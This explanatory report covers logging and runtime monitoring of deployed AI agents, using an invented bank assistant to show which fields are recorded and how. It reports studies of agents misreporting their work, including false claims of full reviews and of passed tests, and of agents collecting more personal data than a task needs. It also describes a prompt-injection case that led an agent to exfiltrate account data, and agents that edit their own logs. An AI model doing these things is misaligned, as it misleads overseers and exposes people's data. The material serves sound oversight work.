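# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI assistants: what gets logged and when monitoring is increased

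## The assistant, its tools and the reasons for monitoring it

An AI assistant, or agent, is a system built on a language model that carries out a user's request by choosing and calling tools, which are outside software such as a database, a Python interpreter or a web browser. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agents' records, points out that an assistant with tools can retrieve private data, change records in other systems, send messages and run code, sometimes irreversibly. Runtime monitoring means observing and assessing such an assistant after deployment, using records made as it works.

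Companies are adopting AI agents faster than they are developing ways to control them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported having a mature model for governing them.

### How the assistant works

The language model never touches the database itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a contract between the model and an application. The application lists the available tools and the form their inputs take, and the model decides when to call them. The work then goes round in a loop:

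1. The application sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, for example the text of a database query.
3. The application runs the query and collects the result.
4. The application sends the model the whole conversation again, with the result added.
5. The model asks for another tool or writes its answer. The loop ends when it stops asking for tools.

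A tool call is one request to a tool, together with its arguments and result. A run is everything the assistant does from receiving a request until it finishes or stops. A trace is the linked records of one run.

The application normally handles each tool request before it runs, so it is the natural place to keep records. But Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and several searches may finish before the application receives a response. That response lists the tool calls and their results, but it usually arrives too late to stop them.

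Questions about company data require additional steps. *Beyond Document Retrieval*, a 2026 paper on agents that query business databases, has the agent identify the customer or subject, check access, choose a source, write a query, run it, apply any restrictions to the results and summarise what is left. The answer can still be fluent even if the agent makes a mistake at any of these steps.

### An invented case: why did loan arrears rise?

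Staff at an invented EU bank ask a data analysis assistant questions about the bank's loans. The assistant has read-only access to customer records and can run Python. It may read a web page, and it writes up its findings as a report.

An analyst asks why loan arrears rose last quarter. The assistant looks up the available tables and queries arrears by type of loan. The query joins two tables on the wrong column and returns nothing, so the assistant corrects the join and tries again. Variable-rate mortgages account for most of the rise. The assistant loads 4,000 borrowers' records, including names, incomes and payment histories, into Python to look for a pattern, and opens a web page about interest rates. It then writes a one-page report, concluding that arrears rose because repayments on variable-rate mortgages went up.

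If the assistant does 10,000 runs a day with about 20 tool calls each, it makes 200,000 tool calls a day, or 73 million a year. Twenty calls a run is a reasonable guess. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 104 questions modelled on the work of six companies. The agents averaged 12.7, 24.9 and 30.3 tool calls a question, about ten of them database queries, and one agent averaged 159 on its hardest question. The test data was deliberately messy, so a bank with tidy tables might see fewer calls. The number of runs is plausible too, since the same paper cites an Uber system that handles more than 1.2 million queries a month, four times the invented bank's 300,000 runs.

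OpenAI's staff already use a similar assistant. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how it takes questions in plain language, runs database queries, searches the web and publishes reports. Each employee can reach only the tables they already have permission to see. The assistant shows a summary of its assumptions and steps beside each answer, with links to the query results, so users can check the analysis.

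### What the final answer leaves out

The fictional bank's one-page report does not show that the assistant read 4,000 named borrowers' records when totals by group might have been enough. It also does not show which web page the assistant opened, or whether a copy of the records is still in the Python workspace. Read-only access prevents the assistant from changing the customer database, but not from creating new files or sending data out of the bank in the address of a web request.

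An assistant could describe all this in its answer, but the evidence, most of it from coding agents, suggests that such descriptions are unreliable. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their tool records in 5,851 real coding sessions. The average message referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Much of that gap is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and a message that mentioned them all would be as long as the log. Some cases are harder to excuse, such as an agent that reported that all tests had passed when its log contained no test run.

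*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents give misleading reports of their work. The researchers asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

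The rate looks lower in ordinary use, though still high. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the underlying records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The study used the same public collection of sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so the two results are not independent.

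None of these studies covers an assistant that writes reports on loan arrears. In data analysis, though, a wrong query can run without raising an error. In *AgentOnto* (2026), a test on 606 data requests, the multi-step database methods returned a result for more than 92% of requests, yet between 44.0% and 56.5% had errors of meaning that nothing flagged. The paper compares those methods with a system it proposes, so the figures may be biased in that system's favour. Ma and colleagues were not proposing a system, and the best agent they tested still got only 57% of answers right on the first attempt. Newer models probably do better. About nine in ten of the wrong answers came from a bad plan or faulty code, and relatively few from choosing the wrong data, which matters for deciding what to log. One agent, for example, mislabelled patients' sex because its search for the word "male" also matched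 "female", an error that a reader would need the code to find.

The answer also doesn't cover data that moves between tools. *AgentRaft* (2026) reports that five widely used agents, tested in a controlled environment with made-up requests, all passed on more data than the task needed. In the affected runs, 12,219 of the 15,356 data fields they sent (79.57%) were unnecessary. This percentage excludes runs without the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

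### Logging, monitoring and intervention

Logging is making records, monitoring is assessing them, and intervention is stopping or changing a run. In the arrears case, logging would record that a query returned 4,000 borrowers' records. Monitoring would detect that the query had retrieved data on named individuals to answer a question about totals. Intervention would keep the result from the model, either entirely or until a person approved it.

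An organisation can log an assistant's activity without reviewing it or intervening, and the log may still be useful after a complaint. Intervention is more demanding because it has to happen inside the assistant's tool-calling loop. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes ready-made code that runs this loop automatically, and directs developers to write the loop themselves if they want human approval, custom logging or conditions on what may run.

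Records also differ in what they hold. Metadata are facts about a step, such as its time, the tool's name, the user's identity and whether the call succeeded. The payload is the content the step handled: prompts, tool arguments, returned data and answers. For the arrears query, the metadata would show a successful call to the loans database at 10:42 on behalf of a particular analyst. The payload would include the query and all 4,000 borrowers' records. However, Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 90 studies of agent logs, warn that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

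### Who runs the assistant and who sees its data

Responsibility for the records depends partly on who supplies the assistant. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the EU AI Act's definition of a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds an assistant for its own staff can be both. If the bank buys the assistant from a software firm, the firm is normally the provider and the bank is the deployer.

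The model company, whose language model answers the assistant's requests, is a third party. It may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the assistant, but it can still receive a lot of the bank's data. The application sends the conversation back to the model at every round, so any borrowers' records in a tool result also go to the model company, unless the bank runs the model on its own machines.

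### What practitioners report

The most systematic account of the difficulties is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants, and sorts monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column of the table below applies each category to the invented bank.

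| Category | NIST's question, in short | An example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are the arrears figures still right after a table changes? |
| Operational | Is service consistent across the infrastructure? | Do queries fail at the end of the month? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and of high quality? | Can analysts follow how a report reached its figures? |
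| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Did a web page contain instructions aimed at the assistant? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Did a run use more personal data than the law allows? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do the reports lead to worse treatment of some borrowers? |

In 2025, participants complained of a lack of trusted standards, and one said, "It’s often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." NIST (2026) has since listed an AI Agent Standards Initiative among its projects, in slides for an April webinar.

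Scattered logs were another difficulty. When a system runs across many machines, each part may keep its own records, which somebody has to combine. At the bank, the application, the database, the Python environment and the model company could each hold part of the record of the arrears run.

One participant raised privacy as an obstacle to monitoring and wanted to know how to review system logs while preserving it. Rao and colleagues also cite research by Chan and others on how timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help an outsider identify its user, even when the agent's identifier reveals nothing. Leaving out the payload therefore reduces the privacy risk but does not remove it.

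NIST AI 800-4 records practitioners' views and published opinion. It does not test any monitoring method, and its workshop quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. It is good evidence of what troubles people who monitor these systems, but it does not show which remedies work.

### The log as a store of sensitive data

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the EU's main data protection law, requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the stated purpose. This principle is called data minimisation. The UK regulator, the ICO, applies the same wording and tells organisations to work out the minimum personal data they need and hold no more.

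Investigators can answer more questions with a fuller log. With metadata alone, the bank could tell that the assistant queried the loans database for an analyst. An investigator would want the query, the code and probably some of the returned data to find out whether the assistant needed the borrowers' names, or whether its arithmetic was right.

But if one run in a hundred draws 4,000 customer records, as the arrears run did, a log that keeps every result would accumulate 400,000 copies of customer records a day. The bank's database limits which tables each employee can see, but the log gathers results from everybody's runs in one place, so anyone with access to it could read records they would never have had permission to query. Deleting those results would remove that danger, but also much of the evidence the bank would need to find out what went wrong.

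## What the record of one run should contain

After a complaint, the bank might need to find out who asked for the borrowers' records, whether that person had the right to see them, why the assistant fetched names and who else received them. The bank can answer these questions from a log entry only if somebody chose the right fields beforehand.

Wang and colleagues compare logging methods by where, what and how they record. "Where" is the level of detail: the whole run, each call to a model or tool, or the messages between agents and other components. "What" covers five kinds of information: execution context (which agent was acting, its state and what the action was connected to), inputs and results, runtime metadata such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. "How" is whether the recording code sits inside the assistant's own software or intercepts traffic at its edge, for example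 at a gateway.

Under these strict criteria, a method gets no credit for inputs and results if it records only call identifiers, times and status, and no credit for permissions if it records only the agent's identity. An entry showing that the assistant successfully queried the loans database at 10:42 for a particular analyst would therefore count only as runtime metadata, one of the five kinds of information.

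### One query, written out in full

The table gives a possible record of the query that fetched 4,000 borrowers' records in the arrears run. The right-hand column lists what the bank could not establish if a given field were missing. Tokens, in the cost row, are the word fragments model companies use to measure text.

| Field | Sample value | What the bank could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
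| Run, step and parent step | Run 58213, step 9, requested in model response 8 | Which request led to the query, and what the assistant did next |
| Time and duration | 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 (UTC+2), 1.8 seconds | Which entry in the database's own log matches this one |
| User | Analyst A-2291, credit risk team | Who asked |
| Assistant | Loans assistant, account LA-03 | Whether the assistant or some other program ran the query |
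| Purpose | Explain the rise in arrears, third quarter; totals by type of loan | Whether the task needed named borrowers |
| Versions | Model release of 2 September; instructions 14; query tool 3.2 | Whether a software change caused the behaviour, and which other runs it affected |
| Tool and arguments | Loans database: select name, income and payment history for variable-rate borrowers in arrears | Whether the assistant asked for names or the tool added them |
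| Data source and label | Borrowers table, "confidential: personal data" | Which runs touched personal data, short of reading every query |
| Permissions in force | Read-only; credit risk team may read the borrowers table; access rules of 1 October | Whether the analyst had access on that day |
| Policy decision and approval | Allowed under rule 12; no human approval needed | Whether any control checked the query, and why it let the query through |
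| Result | 4,000 rows, 6 columns; full copy held separately as R-7731 | How many people the query affected, and whether the report's figures are right |
| Status, errors and retries | Succeeded at first attempt | Whether the result was complete |
| Cost | 160,000 tokens added to the next model request | Why this run cost more than similar ones |
| Destination of the result | Model company; Python workspace | Who holds a copy of the records |

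Some gaps in the record are easier to fill later than others. If the purpose were missing, an investigator could read the analyst's original question, provided the bank had kept it. The bank's data catalogue might still hold the sensitivity label. Permissions are harder to recover because staff change teams and administrators change rules, so looking up the analyst's access in December could give the wrong answer about October.

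Losing the run and step numbers would probably do the most damage. If the bank's 200,000 daily tool calls fall within an eight-hour working day, the assistant averages about seven a second, so timestamps alone would not show which calls belonged to the same run. Recording the analyst's identity would not solve this if one analyst had two runs open at once.

The bank can record the user, the purpose and the versions once per run, in an opening entry that each later step points to, instead of repeating them 20 times. This works as long as the log also notes any change during the run, such as the application switching to a different model halfway through because the usual one is overloaded.

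### Whose authority the assistant used

The database's log may name only the assistant's account, because the assistant connects with it. The bank then has to trace the account's actions back to a person. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They conclude that few documented deployments let people reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards.

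They describe every tool call by seven items, which also serve as a list of audit fields:

- the chain of people, organisations and agents through which authority passed
- the operation
- its target
- its arguments
- the scope of what the user delegated
- the time and session
- evidence of where the content behind the call came from

The chain can have up to five layers: the user, the organisation that runs the assistant, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool. Recording the whole chain matters because of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. For example, if the assistant's account could read every table and the assistant did not check each user's own access, a member of the marketing team could obtain loan records by asking for them, but a log entry that named only the assistant's account would look normal.

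The delegated task is narrower than the user's permissions. The analyst in the arrears case may read any borrower's file, but asked only about totals. The bank would therefore find nothing wrong with the query for 4,000 named records if it checked only permissions. It would have to compare the query with the purpose of the task to see the problem.

Evidence of where content came from is also needed because a web page may contain hidden instructions, which the assistant may follow with the analyst's full authority. If those instructions led to a database query, the chain from analyst to assistant to database would be intact, and only a record of what the model had read beforehand would explain the query. In the arrears run, the assistant opened the web page after it had fetched the borrowers' records, so the page can't have prompted that query. It could have affected anything the assistant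 did later, including what it put in the report or in the address of another web request.

Wang and colleagues compare 16 logging methods from published research and find that most record inputs, outputs, times and context, while fewer record permissions or reasoning. They give three examples of methods that record permissions and two of methods that record reasoning. They attribute the difference to effort, because software can capture a call's inputs and timing by observing it, but somebody has to attach the permissions deliberately. The comparison covers only published research, so it doesn't show how often companies record permissions in practice. Banks already keep access logs for their databases, and connecting those logs to the assistant's steps may be the harder task.

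The log should record policy decisions, including refusals. A blocked query never reaches the database and leaves no entry there, yet a series of blocked attempts may be the clearest sign that something is wrong. When a person approves an action, the log should record who approved it and what they saw, because someone who saw only "query on borrowers table" did not knowingly approve the release of 4,000 names.

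### Which version did the work

The same question can produce a different query after a change to the language model, the bank's standing instructions, a tool or the database's tables, so the record should include the version of each. For the model, it should include the exact release used, because the name in an application's request may be a general label that the model company later points at a newer release.

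Version records take little storage and contain no personal data. They also let the bank trace a fault from one bad run to the others it affected. If version 3.2 of the query tool had started adding names to every result, the bank could find within minutes every run that used it. Without the version, it would have to examine the results, if it had kept them.

The log has to keep the Python code itself, because the assistant writes it only for that run and it has no version number. An error in the code, like the faulty search for "male" that Ma and colleagues found, is visible nowhere else.

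### What the assistant collected but did not mention

Tool arguments and results are the bulkiest and most sensitive part of the record, so keeping them needs a strong justification. The best evidence for keeping them comes from *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested how often assistants collect personal data that a task does not require.

The researchers wrote 1,182 tasks in 16 fields, including healthcare and finance, and gave ten language models the same eight tools for reading invented records and for writing or sending output. The tests involved no attacker or malicious user. Before running any model, the researchers defined the minimum data for each task, counting an item as necessary only if the assistant could not complete the task correctly without it. They also made sure that every task could be completed without going beyond this minimum.

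In one healthcare task, the assistant needed a patient's glucose level and one other blood test result. It could ask the database for only those two fields or for the full record, which included the patient's national identity number and home address. Other tasks tested whether the assistant would open an unrelated file, load a full history when the user had asked about today, or read a document marked confidential.

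All ten models collected more data than their tasks required, at rates ranging from 6.77% of tasks for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rate was 48.22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.56% for GPT-5.1. Models that completed more tasks also tended to collect more unnecessary data (rank correlation 0.82), though GPT-5.1 collected less than its ability would suggest.

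The newest of these models date from 2025, and current ones may behave differently. The tasks also gave the assistant a chance to collect too much data, and the researchers counted data as unnecessary if it was useful only for confirmation. The rates therefore don't estimate how often the bank's assistant would over-collect, but they do make it hard to assume that it wouldn't.

After each task, the researchers switched off the tools and asked the assistant a pointed question about the sensitive fact, to see whether its answers would have revealed the problem. In 1.18% to 6.60% of tasks, depending on the model, the assistant had collected unnecessary data but disclosed the sensitive fact neither in its original answer nor under questioning, so a reviewer who read only the conversation would have found nothing wrong. The share of tasks in which the original answer alone did not reveal the problem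 may be larger, because some models disclosed the fact only when asked.

A leak in the conversation is also weak evidence about what the assistant fetched. In an average of 13.04% of tasks, the model disclosed the sensitive fact under questioning even though the researchers had detected no unnecessary collection.

Zhang and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they logged the name, arguments and returned data of every tool call. The arguments showed whether the assistant had chosen the broad request or the narrow one. They counted a case as collection only if the returned data showed that personal information had reached the model. At a bank, too, a broad request may return less personal information than a narrow one. A query for every column may return no names if the database hides them from the assistant, while a query for a single column of staff notes may return dozens.

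The bank may not need to keep every value to detect over-collection. Column names and a row count would show that the arrears query took names and incomes for 4,000 people. But with only those, the bank couldn't check the arithmetic in the report or detect a name in the staff notes.

Judging whether a run accessed "too much" also depends on the purpose field. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the workflow's owner set the minimum with a privacy reviewer or someone who knows the data, and that the assistant have no part in the decision. At the bank, the purpose could be a category such as "portfolio totals", linked to a list of permitted tables and columns. Free text such as "look into arrears" would help a human investigator but would be hard to check automatically.

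Telling the assistant to collect less helps only partly. When the researchers added such an instruction for five of the models, the rate of unnecessary collection fell by 3.73 to 12.69 percentage points but stayed above half its original level in all five.

### Errors, retries and the final report

The faulty join in the arrears run returned no rows but raised no error. A log that recorded only errors would have missed it, as would one that overwrote the first attempt with the second. If both attempts are logged, the bank can see what the assistant changed and judge whether the correction was sound. Repeatedly rewriting a query until it returns a plausible number is a worse sign than fixing an obvious mistake.

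Retries also affect the assistant's cost and its load on other systems. A run with 150 queries stands out if the typical run has 20. The cause may be a hard question, a loop that fails to stop or somebody extracting data in small pieces. The bank can't distinguish these causes from the count alone, but it can use the count to decide which runs to examine. Recording the count requires no personal data beyond the user's identity.

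A closing entry should hold the final report or a reference to a stored copy, the list of recipients, and the folder where the assistant saved it. The bank can then recall the report if the figures turn out to be wrong. Keeping the text also lets a reviewer compare the assistant's claims with the recorded steps. Smyth and colleagues used this comparison to catch agents claiming to have read files they had never opened.

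During the run, data can go to the model company, the Python workspace and any outside site the assistant contacts, as well as into the report. The log has to record each destination at the step where the data moved.

### Whether to keep the model's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. At the bank, this text might show that the assistant requested names to group loans by household, or because a web page instructed it to. The query would be the same in both cases, but the bank should respond very differently.

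*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang et al.) reports that GPT-5.1 noted confidentiality markings in its reasoning and collected the data anyway. From the tool calls alone, a reviewer could not have told whether the model had missed the markings or ignored them. The distinction matters because a clearer label might fix an oversight but would do little if the model had already read the label.

Wang and colleagues describe AgentTrace, which stores reasoning alongside the other events of a run, and another method that divides each step into intent, observation, inference, evidence and changes of plan. If the reasoning wasn't recorded, a tool called Watson can propose some afterwards by working backwards from the inputs and outputs. Watson's output is a second model's guess and should be labeled as one.

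The assistant's own account may be little better as evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answer into test questions and examined cases in which the hint changed the model's response. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old and the setting was artificial, but the result shows that reasoning can read well and still omit what decided the answer. Some model companies also return only a summary of the reasoning, so the bank may not have the full text to log.

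Privacy is the other objection. Reasoning about a borrower is likely to repeat the borrower's name and circumstances, which puts another copy of the data in a field that people don't think of as customer data. It may also create data that the bank did not hold before. One group of tasks in *PrivacyPeek* tested whether assistants would gather evidence for sensitive conclusions, such as a pregnancy inferred from a list of purchases. A model that looked through payment histories might likewise write that a borrower seemed to be ill or recently divorced, and the bank would then have a record of that guess if it kept the text.

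A reasonable compromise is to store the assistant's reasoning apart from the rest of the record, restrict who can read it, and delete it after a short time unless somebody flags the run. Investigators can use the reasoning to form a theory about why the assistant acted as it did, but they should use the tool calls to establish what it did.

### OpenTelemetry's common format

A bank that buys tools from several suppliers needs them to use the same names for the same things in their logs. The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes a widely used format for software monitoring data, with conventions for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that contains it. Wang and colleagues cite work that uses these links to connect the workflow, agent, model and tool activity of a single run.

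The conventions define separate spans for agents, models and tools. The table shows the main contents of each span as of late 2025, when the project still labelled the conventions as in development.

| Span | What it covers | Usual contents | Off by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | One invocation of the assistant | Agent's name, model, errors | Standing instructions, messages in and out |
| Model | One request to the language model | Model requested, model that answered, tokens used, errors | Standing instructions, messages in and out, tool definitions |
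| Tool | One tool call | Tool's name, call identifier, errors | Arguments and result |

The payload is not recorded by default because it may be sensitive and large. A developer can turn on recording, or store the payload in a separate system and put only a reference in the span, as the sample record does with the 4,000 rows. Separate storage lets the bank give more people access to the spans than to the borrowers' data.

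With the default settings, the bank would get metadata but would not learn that the assistant had asked for names. This default is sensible for a general-purpose tool, but it does not give an organisation the audit trail it might assume it has.

Even with the payload switched on, the record would have gaps, because the 2025 conventions for generative AI had no standard fields for the purpose of a run, the permissions in force or a human approval. Developers can add their own fields, but doing so loses some of the consistency that made the common format attractive. The conventions were also still changing, so the bank would have to check which version each supplier's software follows.

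### Two draft standards for AI logs

OpenTelemetry standardises how to write records, but the organisation decides what to record. Two standards written with the EU AI Act in mind address what to record, and both were still drafts as of the latest available reports.

The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. Voting on its public draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), closed in February 2026. The standard had reached the final draft stage by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. The German standards body, DIN, lists the national edition as a project in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Such listings can lag behind publication.

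The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and ties it to the Act. The draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both standards as under development in July 2026. The publication date may move because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up their work on the Act. The draft's wording may also change before publication.

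ISO/IEC 24970 makes risk the basis for deciding which events to log. Its 2025 draft sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, and the transmission of user information.
- **Automated monitoring:** adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended field, and model drift, which is a gradual change in how a model performs. This group also includes logging to make model development auditable.
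- **Human oversight:** interventions by users or operators.

In the arrears run, the analyst's question and the finished report would both be triggers. None of the headings mentions tool calls, because the draft covers AI systems of every kind. But elsewhere the draft's possible sources include communication between a system and its components, and the use of stored or external data, and a database query fits both descriptions.

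The draft separates required from recommended information. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, combines the two in one list. It includes error codes and messages, the severity and impact of an error, the failed operation, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery, as well as timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. Most of these items concern failures, so the list would be more useful to the bank in a database outage than after a query that succeeded but returned too much data.

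The European draft groups events by their use. Two classes help in analysing hazardous situations, in which people are exposed to possible harm. CEN counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. Other classes cover signs that the system has changed substantially, events the provider needs to monitor the product in use, and events that help the deployer monitor its operation. If the bank bought its assistant from a software firm, a new version of the model might be logged as a sign of substantial change, and a sudden rise in queries for named borrowers might be logged as an event for the bank, as deployer, to monitor.

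CEN's definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to happen. That would cover an approval that had not arrived when a query ran, which is easy to overlook in a log of the software's actions.

For the Act's logging rule, the European draft also defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct a sufficient account of how the system was functioning from automatic logs. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The version and purpose fields provide most of the information needed for that check. An investigator with a complaint from one borrower needs more than those fields, because an assistant can run the approved version for an approved purpose and still fetch 4,000 names that the task didn't require.

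Neither draft sets one list of fields for every assistant, but the ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to explain and justify, where applicable, the criteria for logging events and any privacy constraints. If the bank left query results out of its log to protect borrowers, it would have to explain why in that documentation.

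## How records are captured and kept trustworthy

The sample record of the arrears query had 14 fields, which software has to fill in while the assistant works. The software's position in the system determines what it can record, and how far an investigator can trust the record depends on who controls the software.

### Capture inside the assistant's software

A wrapper is code placed around a function to record its inputs and outputs. A callback is code that runs whenever a certain event occurs, such as the start of a tool call. Both belong to the application that runs the assistant, so they can record the analyst's question, the model's reply, the run number and the rule that allowed the query. Wang and colleagues found that most published logging methods also work from inside the application.

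Internal capture misses what happens outside the application's own code. When the assistant sends Python code to its workspace, the wrapper records the code and whatever the workspace returns. If that code starts another program that copies a file to an outside address, the log may show only a successful call to the Python tool. Internal capture also needs upkeep, because if a developer adds a tool and forgets the wrapper, no calls to that tool are logged.

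### Capture at a boundary

The alternative is to record the assistant's activity as it leaves the application. A tool gateway sits between the assistant and its tools, and can log each call and refuse some of them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends sending any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it notes that some practices may also suit organisations that deploy them.

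*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records an agent's activity at the operating system level. The tool uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. Any program has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, and AgentSight records those events for the agent and every program the agent starts. It also reads the agent's traffic with the language model by attaching to the encryption library at the point where the text is still readable.

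That produces two streams, one of what the model wrote and one of what the computer did. AgentSight joins them using three clues:

- whether the agent's process, or one descended from it, caused the event
- whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response
- whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the event

A second language model then reads the joined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

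In one test, the researchers asked a coding agent to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with hidden text. The text led the agent to send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server, disguised as a build step. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model rated the sequence as a likely attack because it did not fit the task. A log of tool calls might have shown only a successful build command.

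AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, averaging 2.9%. These figures are rough because the researchers ran each task only three times with the tool and three times without it. The attack is also a single case study, which shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms.

At the bank, AgentSight would catch the Python program that copied a file. It would not record that rule 12 had allowed the database query or which analyst had asked for it, unless that information appeared in the text sent to the model. If one server process handled many analysts' runs at once, the first two clues would often fail to separate the runs. A web search that the model company runs on its own servers reaches the bank's operating system only as text in the model's response.

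| Where capture happens | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper or callback in the application | User, purpose, model messages, policy decisions | Programs started by the assistant's code; tools without a wrapper |
| Tool gateway | Arguments and results of every call that passes through it | What happens inside the Python workspace; why the model made the call |
| Operating system or network | Files opened, programs started, outside connections | User's permissions and purpose; work done on other companies' servers |

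The bank would ideally have both internal and boundary records, but Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine them. Events captured at a boundary carry little information about the agent, so they must be matched to the right run and step. AgentSight does this partly by guessing from timing, and a shared identifier would remove much of the guesswork. Organisational habits probably also keep the records separate, since developers tend to run the application's tracing while a security team watches the servers.

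### One identifier from the request to the database

Suppose the assistant gives the borrower query to a subagent, a second agent it starts for one part of the task. The application assigns run number 58213 to the analyst's request, and each component passes the next one that number and the number of the step making the call.

| Record | Run | Step | Called by | Identity in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
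| Application receives the question | 58213 | 1 | None | Analyst A-2291 |
| Assistant delegates the borrower query | 58213 | 8 | Step 1 | Assistant LA-03, for A-2291 |
| Subagent calls the query tool | 58213 | 9 | Step 8 | Subagent LA-03-b, for A-2291 |
| Database runs the query | 58213 | 9 | Step 8 | Database account LA-03 |

The last row is the hardest to get right, because the database doesn't track runs or subagents. A simple method is to have the query tool put the run and step numbers in a comment at the start of the query. The comment doesn't affect the result, but it appears in any access log that keeps the query text. An investigator can then search the database's log for 58213 and trace the query back, step by step, to the analyst's question. The tool should add the comment itself, because the model might omit it or copy the wrong number.

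Without the number, the investigator would have to match the two logs by time. If the clocks could differ by up to a second either way, about 14 calls would be possible matches at seven calls a second. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA says of logs in general that even a fully connected source can be useless in an incident if its data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps.

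A run number in a comment doesn't prove who wrote it, because another program with access to the database could also write 58213. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. If the subagent logged in with the analyst's password instead, the database would record that the analyst had run the query. The post also describes emerging specifications such as Transaction Tokens, which aim to carry authorisation along a chain of people and agents and narrow it at each handover.

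Logs should not contain credentials. NIST warns that people often leave keys and access tokens unprotected in log files, where anyone who can read the log can use them. The risk applies to wrappers that save every argument and to tools like AgentSight that read traffic before encryption.

### Keeping the log out of the assistant's reach

An assistant that can edit its own log can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A web page could contain hidden instructions to delete the log entries about that page. The assistant could also delete entries by accident, for example by clearing old files to free disk space or by restoring the folder that contains the log to an earlier state.

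*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore has the harness add each log record to a store that the agent cannot modify. The harness is all the code that runs between calls to the model, including the loop that executes tools. At the bank, neither the assistant's account nor its Python workspace should hold credentials for the log store. A written instruction to leave the log alone would not be enough. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, and to design their controls accordingly.

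The assistant can still influence the log, because the log contains text that it wrote or read. Shah and Kathrotia cite *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), in which a single planted line defeated a simple check on where content came from in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to identify the source from the tool call that fetched the content and ignore any claim about the source in the content. For example, the log should record a web page as a web page even if its text presents it as an internal bank document.

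### A hash chain

Even if the assistant cannot access the log, an administrator could still change it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct other data to match a given fingerprint.

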